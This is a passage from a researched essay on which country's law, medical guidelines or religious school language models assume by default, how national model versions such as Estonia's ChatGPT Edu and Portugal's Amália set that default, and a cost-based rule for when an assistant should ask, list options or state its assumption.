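| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Single answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

The language of the prompt affected which country's system the models described far more than the developer's country did. Across the three conditions, American models described China's system in 49% of their replies to Chinese prompts, and Chinese models did so in 51%. In English, American models described the American system in 43% of replies, and Chinese models did so in 39%. The effect of language went in the same direction in all seven models under every condition.

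English prompts usually got cautious replies, but when the system prompt demanded a single answer, the share of replies that assumed the United States tripled. The word "concisely" in the "helpful" prompt may also have had an effect, since fewer replies compared countries and more stayed general. So a deployer who asks for short, direct answers to make a product more pleasant could be removing the comparisons that kept it from assuming the United States.

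Models hardly ever answered Chinese prompts with American law. This fits with Mor-Lan and colleagues, who found only a weak tendency towards American answers on their few legal questions. For legal subjects, the default seems to follow the language of the question.

Applying mainland Chinese rules to every question written in simplified Chinese may well suit most of the people who ask, because most of them live in mainland China. But a Chinese student in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance in the language they read most easily would get the wrong rules. The mistake harms migrants like this student, who most need the right answer and are less likely to know the local rules well enough to notice it.

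The prompts contained a few hints about the user's community. The Chinese ones are in simplified characters, and some use mainland legal vocabulary. The prompt about administrative appeals uses the mainland term for the procedure, 行政复议, whose nearest equivalent in Taiwan is 訴願. Two of the English prompts use the American spelling "labor". Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the language from the effects of the translation or of hidden instructions that companies may add to their models.

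The prompts are also bare noun phrases, while a real user would probably write a question with some detail and could reply if the model asked for more. One annotator labelled the whole set, and a second labelled 150 replies and agreed on 83% of them, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The labels record only the country, so a reply labelled "US" might still misstate American law or describe the wrong state's. The study had no users, so it can't show how often people notice that a reply assumes the wrong country, or how often they act on that country's rules.

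### Is 134/84 high blood pressure?

Suppose a healthy 50-year-old has a blood pressure of 134/84 at a clinic. The first number is the pressure when the heart beats and the second is the pressure between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. Doctors call persistently high blood pressure hypertension, but they disagree about how high it must be to count.

The American threshold for hypertension is 130/80. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) lists an upper number of 130–139 or a lower number of 80–89 as stage 1 hypertension, as the 2017 guideline did. In England, NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the health service, sets the threshold at 140/90 in the clinic. Doctors must then confirm the diagnosis with an average of at least 135/85 from readings taken at home or by a portable monitor. NICE's latest amendment,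 in February 2026, didn't change the threshold. It added advice on healthy living for people whose blood pressure is raised but who don't have hypertension, according to NICE's *Update information*.

Europe has two more guidelines, from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) and the European Society of Hypertension (ESH). *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* compares both with the American guideline. The table adds the English guideline and applies all four to this patient. "Risk" means the estimated chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years.

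| Guideline | Category for 134/84 | When to offer drugs at this level |
|---|---|---|
| American, 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | If risk is at least 7.5%, or if changes in lifestyle don't lower the reading |
| ESC, 2024 | Elevated blood pressure | If risk is high and three months of lifestyle changes haven't worked |
| ESH, 2023 | High-normal | Mainly if the patient already has cardiovascular disease |
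| NICE, amended 2026 | Not hypertension | Not for blood pressure alone |

The answer "Yes, that's stage 1 hypertension" is therefore good in Chicago but poor in Leeds. *Shifting Thresholds* notes that under the European guidelines, many Americans with stage 1 hypertension would at first get only lifestyle advice.

The shared vocabulary makes the mismatch harder to see. "Elevated" blood pressure means a first number of 120–129 to American doctors but 120–139 in the ESC's guideline. Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026), in a commentary on the American guideline titled *2025 AHA/ACC… guideline for the prevention… of high blood pressure in adults*, complain that such differences hinder communication between doctors and patients. Pluricentric languages have the same problem with terms like "first floor", which is at street level in New York and one flight up in London.

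The guidelines differ more in their labels than in the treatment they recommend. Kanbay and colleagues find that the American guideline and the two European ones mostly agree on who should get drugs, and on a target below 130/80 for most patients. These three disagree mainly about people at lower risk and about whether to aim for a first number below 120. NICE's usual target is higher, below 140/90 for people under 80.

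Medical centres also differ from legal ones because they make claims about the same human body. A clinical trial can show that one guideline's threshold prevents more strokes than another's, but Britain's choice of when to end its tax year can't be tested this way. Kanbay and colleagues want the guidelines to converge, and a patient in Leeds may reasonably want to know what American doctors recommend. The assistant therefore has good reason to mention both thresholds, but not to present the American one as the rule the patient's own doctor will follow.

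Researchers sometimes apply two guidelines to the same people. *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru* counts cases by both the ESH and American definitions, and puts people who meet only the American definition in a separate group. Someone in Lima with a reading of 134/84 and no earlier diagnosis would be in that group.

### Which guideline do models follow?

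Language models strongly default to American guidelines in medical imaging. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) presents 30 fictional cases in which an American guideline conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. The guidelines differed on whether to scan the patient, when, and with which machine. In suspected stroke, for example, American practice favours a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French practice favours an early MRI.

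GPT-o3 (United States), Mistral Large (France) and DeepSeek R1 (China) each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases when no guideline or country was named. With the cases translated into French, they still followed it in 24 to 26.

This is very different from the legal results, where the language of the prompt largely determined which country's law the model used. The French translation was a weaker test here, because the competing guideline was often British, Canadian or European, and French gave the model no particular reason to choose it. Even so, a likely explanation for the difference is that medical knowledge circulates internationally and mostly in English. French radiologists have more reason to read American guidelines than French tax advisers have to read American tax law.

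Bazerbachi and colleagues then named the guideline the model should follow, and finally supplied its text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model received | American guidelines | Other guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline's name | 77–87% | 30–37% |
| The name, plus web search | 80–90% | 50–80% |
| The guideline itself, as a PDF | 93–100% | 80–90% |

Naming the centre worked much less well than it does for European Portuguese, but attaching the document closed most of the gap. Part of that gain may come from a change of product, because the first test used a programming interface and the last two used the companies' websites. The researchers also chose only cases in which guidelines conflict, so the American default would do less harm across all requests for a scan. The three models date from 2024 and 2025.

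Newer models still do better on American guidance. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a 2026 paper by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested seven Gemini models on 731 patient cases, each with an American and an international version. The cases were generated from differences between the American and international editions of a reference work for doctors. The prompt stated the region, so the study measures how well models follow a chosen centre, not which one they choose by default.

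On average, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions than on the international ones. Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points. Supplying the right edition raised it by 18.9 points, to 77%, and cut the gap to 5.4 points. When given the wrong edition, the models scored lower than with no document.

In one of the cases, a 46-year-old woman in Britain has type 2 diabetes and an estimated ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5%. The American edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for nearly everyone with diabetes aged 40 to 75. The international edition, which follows NICE here, recommends routinely offering one only when the risk is at least 10%. A reply mistakenly based on the American edition would recommend a long-term drug that her doctor would not routinely offer.

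Bergamaschi and colleagues also observed replies that mentioned NHS services and calling 999 but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. The British details could easily reassure a reader in Leeds. One language model wrote the cases and another graded the answers. The researchers checked the grader against doctors only on their general set of cases. The "international" edition also draws on several centres, including American ones, so it is a less exact standard than any single country's guideline.

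### Four schools of law

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each has its own methods and established rulings, and Sunni scholars recognise all four as valid. In this respect they resemble the standards of a pluricentric language more than tax codes do.

The schools disagree, for example, about whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025, *Sacred or Synthetic?*). Muhammad once held one for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools regard this as a privilege of the Prophet's, so they don't prescribe the prayer for anyone else. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools treat it as a precedent, because nothing shows that it was a privilege.

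The user's location doesn't settle which ruling applies. Most Turks who follow a school are Hanafi and most Moroccans are Maliki, so Turkish and Moroccan neighbours in Brussels may follow different schools. A model that knew the user's exact location would still have to guess their school, which raises the same privacy problem as guessing their ethnicity. The user's vocabulary isn't a reliable guide either. Atif and colleagues point out that *wajib* ("obligatory") has a specific technical meaning in the Hanafi school, while the other schools use it as an equivalent of *fard*, another word for a duty.

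Atif and colleagues built a benchmark, FiqhQA, to test whether models know what each school teaches. They took 120 questions on worship, marriage and similar subjects from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Each question has an answer for each of the four schools in Arabic and English, which makes 960 items. The prompt named the school. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best of the six models.

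| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki | English average | Arabic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

*The columns for the four schools are for questions in English.*

GPT-4o and Gemini did best on questions about the Hanafi school, possibly because more Hanafi material is available online. All six models did worse in Arabic, although the source was in Arabic. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because the judge could mark an answer as only partly correct if it contained extra relevant information. The judge was GPT-4o, which had also drafted the questions and was one of the models tested.

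Accuracy has since improved. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 89% of its questions on Islamic law. The questions were multiple-choice, which are easier than writing out a ruling.

Abdelaal and colleagues also tested which school models choose by default. They asked 26 models 800 questions that named no school, each with four possible answers, one from each school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32–33% of the time. The models had no common bias like the American one in medicine.

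The statistics behind these preferences need checking. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. Its chi-squared value, which measures departure from equal shares, was 16. But choosing one school 35.6% of the time over 800 questions gives a value of at least 48, so GPT-5.1's preference should easily have been significant too. Either the test used far fewer answers or one of the figures is wrong. The format also forced each model to pick one letter, though in a chat it could have described all four positions.

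An assistant can also decline to answer. Atif and colleagues told three models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. On a sample of 48 Arabic questions, Gemini declined 90% of the time and was wrong on only 1%, but it was right on just 9%, or about four questions. GPT-4o never declined in English, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should treat declining as responsible behaviour because wrong guidance can have serious religious consequences.

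Declining to answer is right when the model lacks information about the ruling. If only the user's school is unknown, declining withholds useful information. One sentence is enough to explain that the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe the funeral prayer and the other two do not. People who know their school then have their answer, and anyone else can see why they should ask a scholar.

### Which lessons carry over

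Of the ideas taken from language, asymmetry between centres carries over best. American medical guidelines have become what Muhr called "the default norm", even in models from Paris and Hangzhou. As in language, this reflects the resources behind a centre, not its authority over the user. American doctors publish more, but that doesn't make NICE any less authoritative in Leeds.

Ammon's distinction between valid and legitimate norms is also useful, though the relative importance of validity and legitimacy changes. A tax rule need only be valid, since it binds even people who reject it. A religious school's ruling depends mainly on acceptance by the school's followers. Medical guidelines fall between the two, because doctors may depart from them for good reasons but can face legal trouble for ignoring local practice. Bazerbachi and colleagues note that French courts judge a doctor by what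 a reasonable clinician in France would have done.

The arguments for serving the largest centre are much weaker for law, medical guidance and religious rulings, because members of smaller centres seldom notice when a rule is wrong for them. Choosing a standard by the language of the message works well for spelling, but it gave the Chinese-speaking student in Toronto the wrong country's law.

Levelling stops working because a prayer is either prescribed or not. Lists are a poor way to handle differences in wording, but they work well for rulings and thresholds when there are only a few and readers know which one applies to them.

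Stating which standard to use matters more in law, medicine and religion than in language, but models follow such instructions less reliably. If a guideline appears less in the model's training data, the deployer should supply the document itself. For example, a hospital in Lille that wants French imaging advice should attach the French guideline rather than just name it.

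## Who sets the default in versions adapted for one country?

A government can choose the default once for a whole country, as the hospital in Lille does for its scans, so that users don't have to. An assistant built for Estonian schools, for example, can assume Estonia's curriculum without asking. Estonia and the United Arab Emirates have worked with OpenAI on versions of ChatGPT, while Portugal has financed its own model.

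### ChatGPT in Estonian schools

OpenAI (2025) announced in February 2025 that all students and teachers in Estonia's secondary schools would get ChatGPT Edu, an edition for education systems, starting with the 10th and 11th grades that September. OpenAI later described the Estonian version as a pilot that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (Fintechnews Baltic, 2026) cites the education minister's May 2026 figure that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform. In November, Eurydice, a European information network on education systems, announced that the programme, AI Leap, was expanding across general and vocational education.

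The pilot year had a budget of €4 million, split equally between the education ministry and private partners. According to Apolitical, a website for public servants, the University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI of how the app affects learning. No results seem to be public yet. OpenAI has described encouraging early results for ChatGPT's study mode, but these come from about 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams, so they are weak evidence about Estonian schools.

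Even a good result from the trial wouldn't show whether the app gives students Estonian content, since the trial measures learning. Estonia is also an easy case because hardly any other country uses Estonian, so the language of a message already indicates the country. The national version probably matters more to a Russian-speaking student in Narva, because a general model might apply Russian rules to a question in Russian.

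### A version for the Emirati government

Most public information about the Emirati version comes from one news report. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a ChatGPT for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would keep to the monarchy's political line, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence. The partners were still working out the details. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the country and would show a notice whenever Emirati law blocked an answer.

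No evaluation of this version seems to be public, and it is unclear whether officials use it yet. The partnership has since grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes a five-year agreement between OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools. In a separate pilot, Abu Dhabi has converted some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and a model checks food import applications against them. Officials can trace each assessment to a rule and make the final decision.

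The import checker has to follow Abu Dhabi's rules, because no other country's rules apply to those applications. A political line is also local content, but it concerns what happened or who is right, and that doesn't depend on the country.

### Portugal's own model

Portugal launched Amália, an open model for European Portuguese, on 1 July 2026. Its funding is €5.5 million from the country's recovery plan, plus €1.5 million for a second phase until 2027 (Amado, 2026, *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"*). In September the government said it would bring a prototype to public service counters (Jornal Económico, 2026, *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais para ajudar no atendimento*).

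The AMALIA team built Portugal's national model from EuroLLM, an existing European model, by changing the last phase of its pretraining. The *AMALIA Technical Report* describes adding 5.8 billion tokens from the Portuguese Web Archive, only about 5% of the text in that phase, after removing sites with Brazilian addresses. For post-training, the team used Google's Gemma 3 27B to help translate material and to write answers in European Portuguese, because they considered it the best open model for that variety. Ammon held that a centre has limited autonomy if it takes its model texts from abroad. By that measure, Portugal's national model is less independent than the phrase "digital sovereignty" suggests.

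The table compares Amália with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The first two rows come from the conversation test by Ferreira and colleagues, where 100 means fully European Portuguese. The other rows come from the technical report and are also scored out of 100.

| Test | Amália | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Portuguese with no instruction | 91 | 23 | 10 |
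| European Portuguese on request | 96 | 93 | 33 |
| National school exams, multiple choice | 68 | 81 | 83 |
| National exams in Portuguese, open questions | 66 | 77 | 77 |
| Questions on Portuguese linguistics | 44 | 51 | 50 |

Amália clearly succeeds in changing the default form of Portuguese. But Qwen, which writes mostly Brazilian Portuguese even when told not to, does much better on Portugal's exams. Part of the gap may come from Amália's weaker reasoning rather than weaker knowledge of Portugal, because the exams include mathematics and Amália also trails both models on a separate test of school mathematics. The exam questions date from 2006 to 2023, so any of the models may have seen some of them in training.

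These evaluations all come from the group that built Amália, and no outside evaluation seems to exist. The exam results also leave out the largest commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 64 in the conversation test when it wasn't asked for European Portuguese, but it follows such a request almost perfectly. A deployer in Lisbon could therefore get the same wording from Gemini by adding one line to the system prompt. Amália has other advantages for a government, such as open code and the option of running it on Portuguese computers, but those don't depend on how well it writes.

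Adapting a finished model can also have very little effect. Gervásio 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that researchers trained further for Portugal, scored 12.7 without an instruction, compared with 12.6 for the original Llama. According to Albergotti, OpenAI also localises ChatGPT through post-training, because retraining would cost too much. OpenAI's models and methods are far stronger than Gervásio's, so the same failure is unlikely, but a model labelled as a country's version won't necessarily follow that country's standard by default.

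### Questions that assume Portugal

There is an independent test of national defaults for Portuguese. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (Silva, Gomes and Branco, 2026) presents a public ranking of open models that includes 327 questions written as if one person from Portugal were asking another. The questions, such as "What is the longest bridge?", never name the country. Silva and colleagues point out that any capable model can name the capital of Portugal, but a model asked "What is the capital?" in Portuguese could just as plausibly answer Brasília.

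Gervásio 70B, the best model in the published results, gave the expected answer to 31% of the questions. Gervásio 8B scored 11%, and the Llama model it is based on scored 10%. Amália was not among the models tested. A model could lose a point by answering for Brazil or by not knowing the Portuguese answer, and the scores don't separate the two.

This is a fair test for an assistant at a counter in Lisbon, but it would reward a general assistant for assuming that everyone who writes Portuguese lives in Portugal, when most do not. Every national benchmark rewards the same kind of assumption about its own country. A ranking from Brazil could use the same question about the capital and mark "Lisbon" as wrong. The questions also reflect the ideas of Portuguese culture held by the nine undergraduates, aged 19 to 25, who proposed them. Other annotators then checked the proposals.

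### One model for Latin America

Latam-GPT takes a regional approach. Its developers continued the training of Llama 3.1 70B on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English, much of it from Latin American countries. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of Latin American culture with more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 countries. The paper's results table has an empty row for Latam-GPT, with a note that the scores will follow.

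The table does include PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish. It answered 82.0% of the questions on Spanish-speaking Latin America correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini (81.5%) and slightly below Mistral Medium (83.9%), neither of which specialises in the region. All the models did better on a similar set of questions about Spain. The two sets come from different Wikipedia articles, so the questions about Spain may be easier, but the result is consistent with Spain's advantage in the other audits.

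Latam-GPT's scores on this test would still be weak evidence about its defaults. Many of the questions name a place, as in "In which Mexican state is the *memela* considered a traditional dish?", so they measure knowledge rather than which country a model defaults to. A regional model that is equally accurate about all 20 countries still needs a default for a question about emergency numbers that could come from Mexico or Chile.

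### OpenAI's rule for local versions

On the day Albergotti's report appeared, OpenAI promised in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must state in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify any information it adds.

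Taken literally, the rule forbids some of the most useful changes. A student in Tallinn who asks for the legal drinking age should get 18, and one in Chicago should get 21. Those replies differ in substance, not just in language or tone. The school pilot has the same problem, because a curriculum sets the balance of facts by determining which ones students learn and how much time each gets.

OpenAI presumably doesn't mean the rule to stop local versions from giving the correct drinking age. A more workable version would add the country's name to each of two local replies and then compare them. "The drinking age in Estonia is 18" and "the drinking age in the United States is 21" are both true everywhere, so localisation has only selected the relevant fact. If the replies still contradict each other after the countries are named, localisation has changed the facts.

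| Request | What may differ between versions | Do the replies conflict once each names its country? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drinking age | The number | No |
| Topics for the final history exam | The list of topics | No |
| Official name of the gulf south of Texas | The name | No |
| Whether the Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940 | The account of events | Yes |
| Whether a government tortures prisoners | The account of events | Yes |

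A version for Estonia can teach the Estonian syllabus, but it should give the same account of the Soviet takeover in 1940 as one for Russia. Calling the takeover an occupation is not a local preference that OpenAI could adjust for each customer.

Balance is harder to check than contradiction. A reply may give the government's view in four sentences and its critics' view in one, yet every sentence may be true and there may be no deletion to disclose in a notice. OpenAI's rule forbids this imbalance, but a user who sees only the national version can't detect it. Researchers could put the same questions to the national and global versions and compare the replies, much as Mor-Lan and colleagues compared countries. No such comparison seems to be public.

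### Where the promise stops

The promise about facts applies to products like ChatGPT that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A second set of limits covers all deployments, including those with governments, and rules out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". These limits still leave considerable room for a government that wants an assistant that flatters it.

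OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which bind everyone, from defaults, which come in two strengths. Context alone can shift the weaker defaults, such as tone and style. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. Developers can use such instructions to steer a model's point of view within the safety limits.

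A ministry that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models is a developer in this sense. It could apparently tell the assistant to argue the government's case, just as a newspaper could tell one to follow its editorial line. If the Emirati version is for officials only, the consumer promise may not cover it. Whether that matters depends on who reads the output, because a press officer who asks for the official position knows the reply is the government's view, whereas a citizen who asks a government chatbot about the same subject may take the reply as neutral.

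The choice of a country also has no obvious place in the scheme. Spelling resembles style, so it seems reasonable for the model to adapt it silently. Switching from American to Estonian law changes the facts in the reply but doesn't make it less objective. OpenAI acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", so it wants written guidance for such cases.

### The case for national control

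Someone will set the default whether or not the government does. Ivo Visak, speaking for the Estonian programme in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, argues that if Estonia doesn't steer the use of AI in its schools, "it's the market and the private companies that does it". The education ministry has a better claim than a company in San Francisco to decide what Estonian schools teach, because it wrote the curriculum and voters can replace the government that runs the ministry.

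National programmes can also help centres that the market would neglect. European Portuguese, for example, gets little attention from companies that set priorities by number of users. *AMALIA* (Marques, 2026) argues that the language's future depends partly on such projects. The cost is modest for a state, and because Amália is open, anyone can build on it. Smaller and poorer countries can also form partnerships with companies. OpenAI's first group of education partners includes Trinidad and Tobago, with about 1.5 million people, alongside Estonia, Greece, Jordan and others.

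### The case against it

Lino (2026), in *Amália*, asks what problem the Portuguese model solves better than existing alternatives. The published results suggest that it has little advantage in wording, at least over a strong model given a clear instruction. Ledo, in *Amália*, responds to the common expectation of a Portuguese ChatGPT by pointing out that the model isn't meant to be one. That is a fair defence of a small research model, but it weakens the argument that Portugal needs its own model to replace foreign assistants.

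A partnership with a foreign company gives a country less control than the word "sovereign" implies. When OpenAI (2025) first offered governments a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, it said it would coordinate with the US government and that partner countries would invest in Stargate, its data centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". An Estonian ministry can choose the curriculum, but OpenAI still controls the underlying model and can change it.

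The more serious objection is that a government does not represent everyone who lives in the country. Roughly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, many of whom speak Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam or English at home, so fluency in Emirati Arabic would do little for them. Brazilians, the largest foreign community in Portugal, need answers based on Portuguese law when they deal with public offices, but many would prefer those answers in Brazilian wording, which Amália is unusually poor at producing on request. A national version tends to tie the choice of wording to the choice of law, and these are the two choices migrants most need to make separately.

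Governments also have their own interests. In Ammon's terms, a ministry's exam syllabus is valid because schools must follow it, and public debate can show whether teachers and parents also accept it as legitimate. A monarchy's political line may have the same official backing, but where the law restricts criticism, nobody can tell how many people accept it.

How much say a government should have therefore depends on the subject. It has the most authority over things it decides, such as tax deadlines, emergency numbers and school syllabuses. It shares authority over wording with dictionary editors, writers and teachers, as the long argument over Austria's dictionary showed. It has no special authority over historical facts or judgements of its own conduct, and a version that defers to it on those subjects goes beyond adapting to the country.

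### Users outside the national version

National versions work because the deployer already knows the country. They are a form of explicit selection, made by an institution for all users. This helps in a school, where few students would change a setting, but the chosen country can still be the wrong one for a particular question. For example, a student in Tallinn who asks about university admission may be planning to study in Helsinki.

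Versions adapted for one country also leave the general assistant unchanged. A woman in Porto who opens an ordinary chatbot gets that chatbot's default, regardless of which default Amália uses at the tax office, and the chatbot may still lack the information that she is in Portugal.

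## When should the model ask, state its assumption or simply answer?

Suppose the woman in Porto asks the chatbot, in Portuguese, when her tax return is due, without naming a country. The chatbot could give Brazil's deadline, ask where she pays tax, list the deadlines for both countries, or give one deadline and name the country it assumed. The best choice depends on how likely each country is, how much harm the wrong deadline would do and how much a question would inconvenience her.

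### The rule

Let p(i) be the probability that the user belongs to centre i, and L(a, i) the cost to that user of receiving reply a. The best reply without a question is the one with the lowest expected cost:

> expected cost of a = p(1) × L(a, 1) + p(2) × L(a, 2) + … for every centre

Let q be what it costs the user to answer a question, and assume that the model then gives the right reply, which costs nothing. The rule for asking is:

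> ask only if q < the lowest expected cost of any reply without a question

The model should ask only if the question is less trouble to the user than the harm it is expected to prevent. The model can also give a list or state its assumption without asking, so a question has to be better than either of those as well as the plain answer.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, express the same rule in terms of benefits. A question's value is the expected benefit of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected benefit of acting now. In their program, a language model estimates the probabilities, generates the user's possible answers and asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the program acts. In tests that included a guessing game, medical diagnosis and online shopping, it matched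 or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

However, the researchers set the stakes themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal. A general assistant has to estimate both the stakes and the user's country.

### Three requests at odds of 90 to 10

The examples below assume a 90% chance of Brazil and a 10% chance of Portugal, given the signals in the message. All the penalties are illustrative. One point equals the trouble of answering a short question when nothing is urgent.

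| Cost to the user | Recipe spelling | Tax deadline | Emergency number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong centre, never corrected | 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Answering a question or sending a correction | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| Reading a list of both centres | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Reading a stated assumption | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 |

A question costs 300 points in an emergency because of the delay. The next table gives the expected cost of each reply.

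| Reply | Recipe spelling | Tax deadline | Emergency number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply answer for Brazil | **0.05** | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| List both | 1 | 2 | **20** |
| State the assumption, and everyone notices it | 0.15 | **0.3** | 40 |
| State the assumption, and one reader in ten overlooks it | 0.15 | 1.29 | 137 |

When asked for the recipe, the model should simply answer. A Portuguese reader loses half a point if the recipe uses Brazilian spelling, and even sending a correction would be more trouble than that.

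For the tax deadline, a plain answer is a poor choice, and even if the model were 99% sure of Brazil, it would be no better than asking. Stating the assumption carries a penalty of 0.2 points for everyone, plus 1 point for the 10% who have to correct it, for an average of 0.3. This is lower than the penalty for asking, but asking becomes the better choice if more than about 7% of the Portuguese readers overlook the assumption. For legal questions, Wang and Suresh recommend either asking for the location or stating the answer's scope, and the choice between them depends largely on how prominent the statement is.

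When someone asks in Portuguese for the emergency number, the model should list both countries at once, as in "Brazil: 192. Portugal: 112." If it assumed Brazil and said so, a user in Portugal would have to write again and wait. The same question in Spanish would need a longer list, with countries grouped by number.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested what changes when users can correct an assistant. Their program, which weighs asking against acting much as Dong's does, answered ambiguous questions for simulated users, either with one final answer or with the chance to be corrected. When users could correct it, the program asked less, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods in this test needed more questions and more corrections.

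The simulated users knew what they had meant and corrected any answer that didn't match it. The woman in Porto can't do this if the chatbot gives her Brazil's deadline without naming Brazil. The result therefore supports answering first only when the reply names the country it applies to, or when the mismatch is as easy to notice as a foreign spelling.

### Who bears the remaining errors?

The choice with the lowest average loss can still distribute that loss very unevenly. In the recipe example, the average loss is 0.05 points, but every Portuguese user loses 0.5 and every Brazilian loses 0. A Portuguese user who receives a thousand such replies loses 500 points and a Brazilian loses none, although the model followed the rule each time.

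Higher stakes don't always protect a very small community. Suppose 999 of a product's 1,000 users are in Brazil, one is in Timor-Leste, and all of them ask for a tax deadline. The total penalty is 100 points for simply answering for Brazil, 201 for stating the assumption and 1,000 for asking. Under the rule, the model therefore simply answers for Brazil, and the person in Timor-Leste gets the wrong deadline every time.

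The model can instead minimise the worst regret. Regret is a user's loss from a reply minus their loss from the best possible reply. The model finds the largest regret that each reply could cause for any centre, then picks the reply with the smallest maximum. In the three examples, the best possible reply is a plain answer for the right country, which causes no loss, so each user's regret equals their loss. The table assumes that everyone notices a stated assumption.

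| Regret: Brazilian user / Portuguese user | Recipe spelling | Tax deadline | Emergency number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply answer for Brazil | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 10,000 |
| Simply answer for Portugal | 0.5 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 10,000 / 0 |
| Ask first | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 300 / 300 |
| List both | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 20 / 20 |
| State that the answer is for Brazil | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 10 / 310 |

Both rules favor giving the list for the emergency number. For the tax deadline, the worst-regret rule favors asking, because asking has a worst case of 1 point and stating the assumption has a worst case of 1.2. Asking leaves each Portuguese user 0.2 points better off than stating the assumption would, but each Brazilian 0.8 worse off. Among 100 users, the 10 Portuguese gain 2 points in total and the 90 Brazilians lose 72.

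For the recipe, Brazil and Portugal tie at 0.5 because this rule ignores how many people belong to each centre. The result also depends on which centres are listed, since an extremely unlikely country counts as much as a likely one. Minimising average trouble neglects the smallest centres, while minimising worst regret can cause most users a lot of trouble for a very small benefit to the rest.

A developer could combine the two by limiting the harm to any one centre and choosing the reply with the lowest average harm within that limit. With a limit of 50 points, the model would still use Brazilian spelling for the recipe and list both emergency numbers. It would never give a Brazilian tax deadline without qualification, however few users were in Timor-Leste. The limit can't be calculated, because it depends on a judgement about fairness, and limiting the harm from each reply doesn't stop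 small mismatches from adding up.

### Do models ask when they should?

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared models' judgements of whether questions were ambiguous with their replies to the same kinds of question. The models often recognised ambiguity when asked to look for it, but overwhelmingly gave direct answers in ordinary use. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

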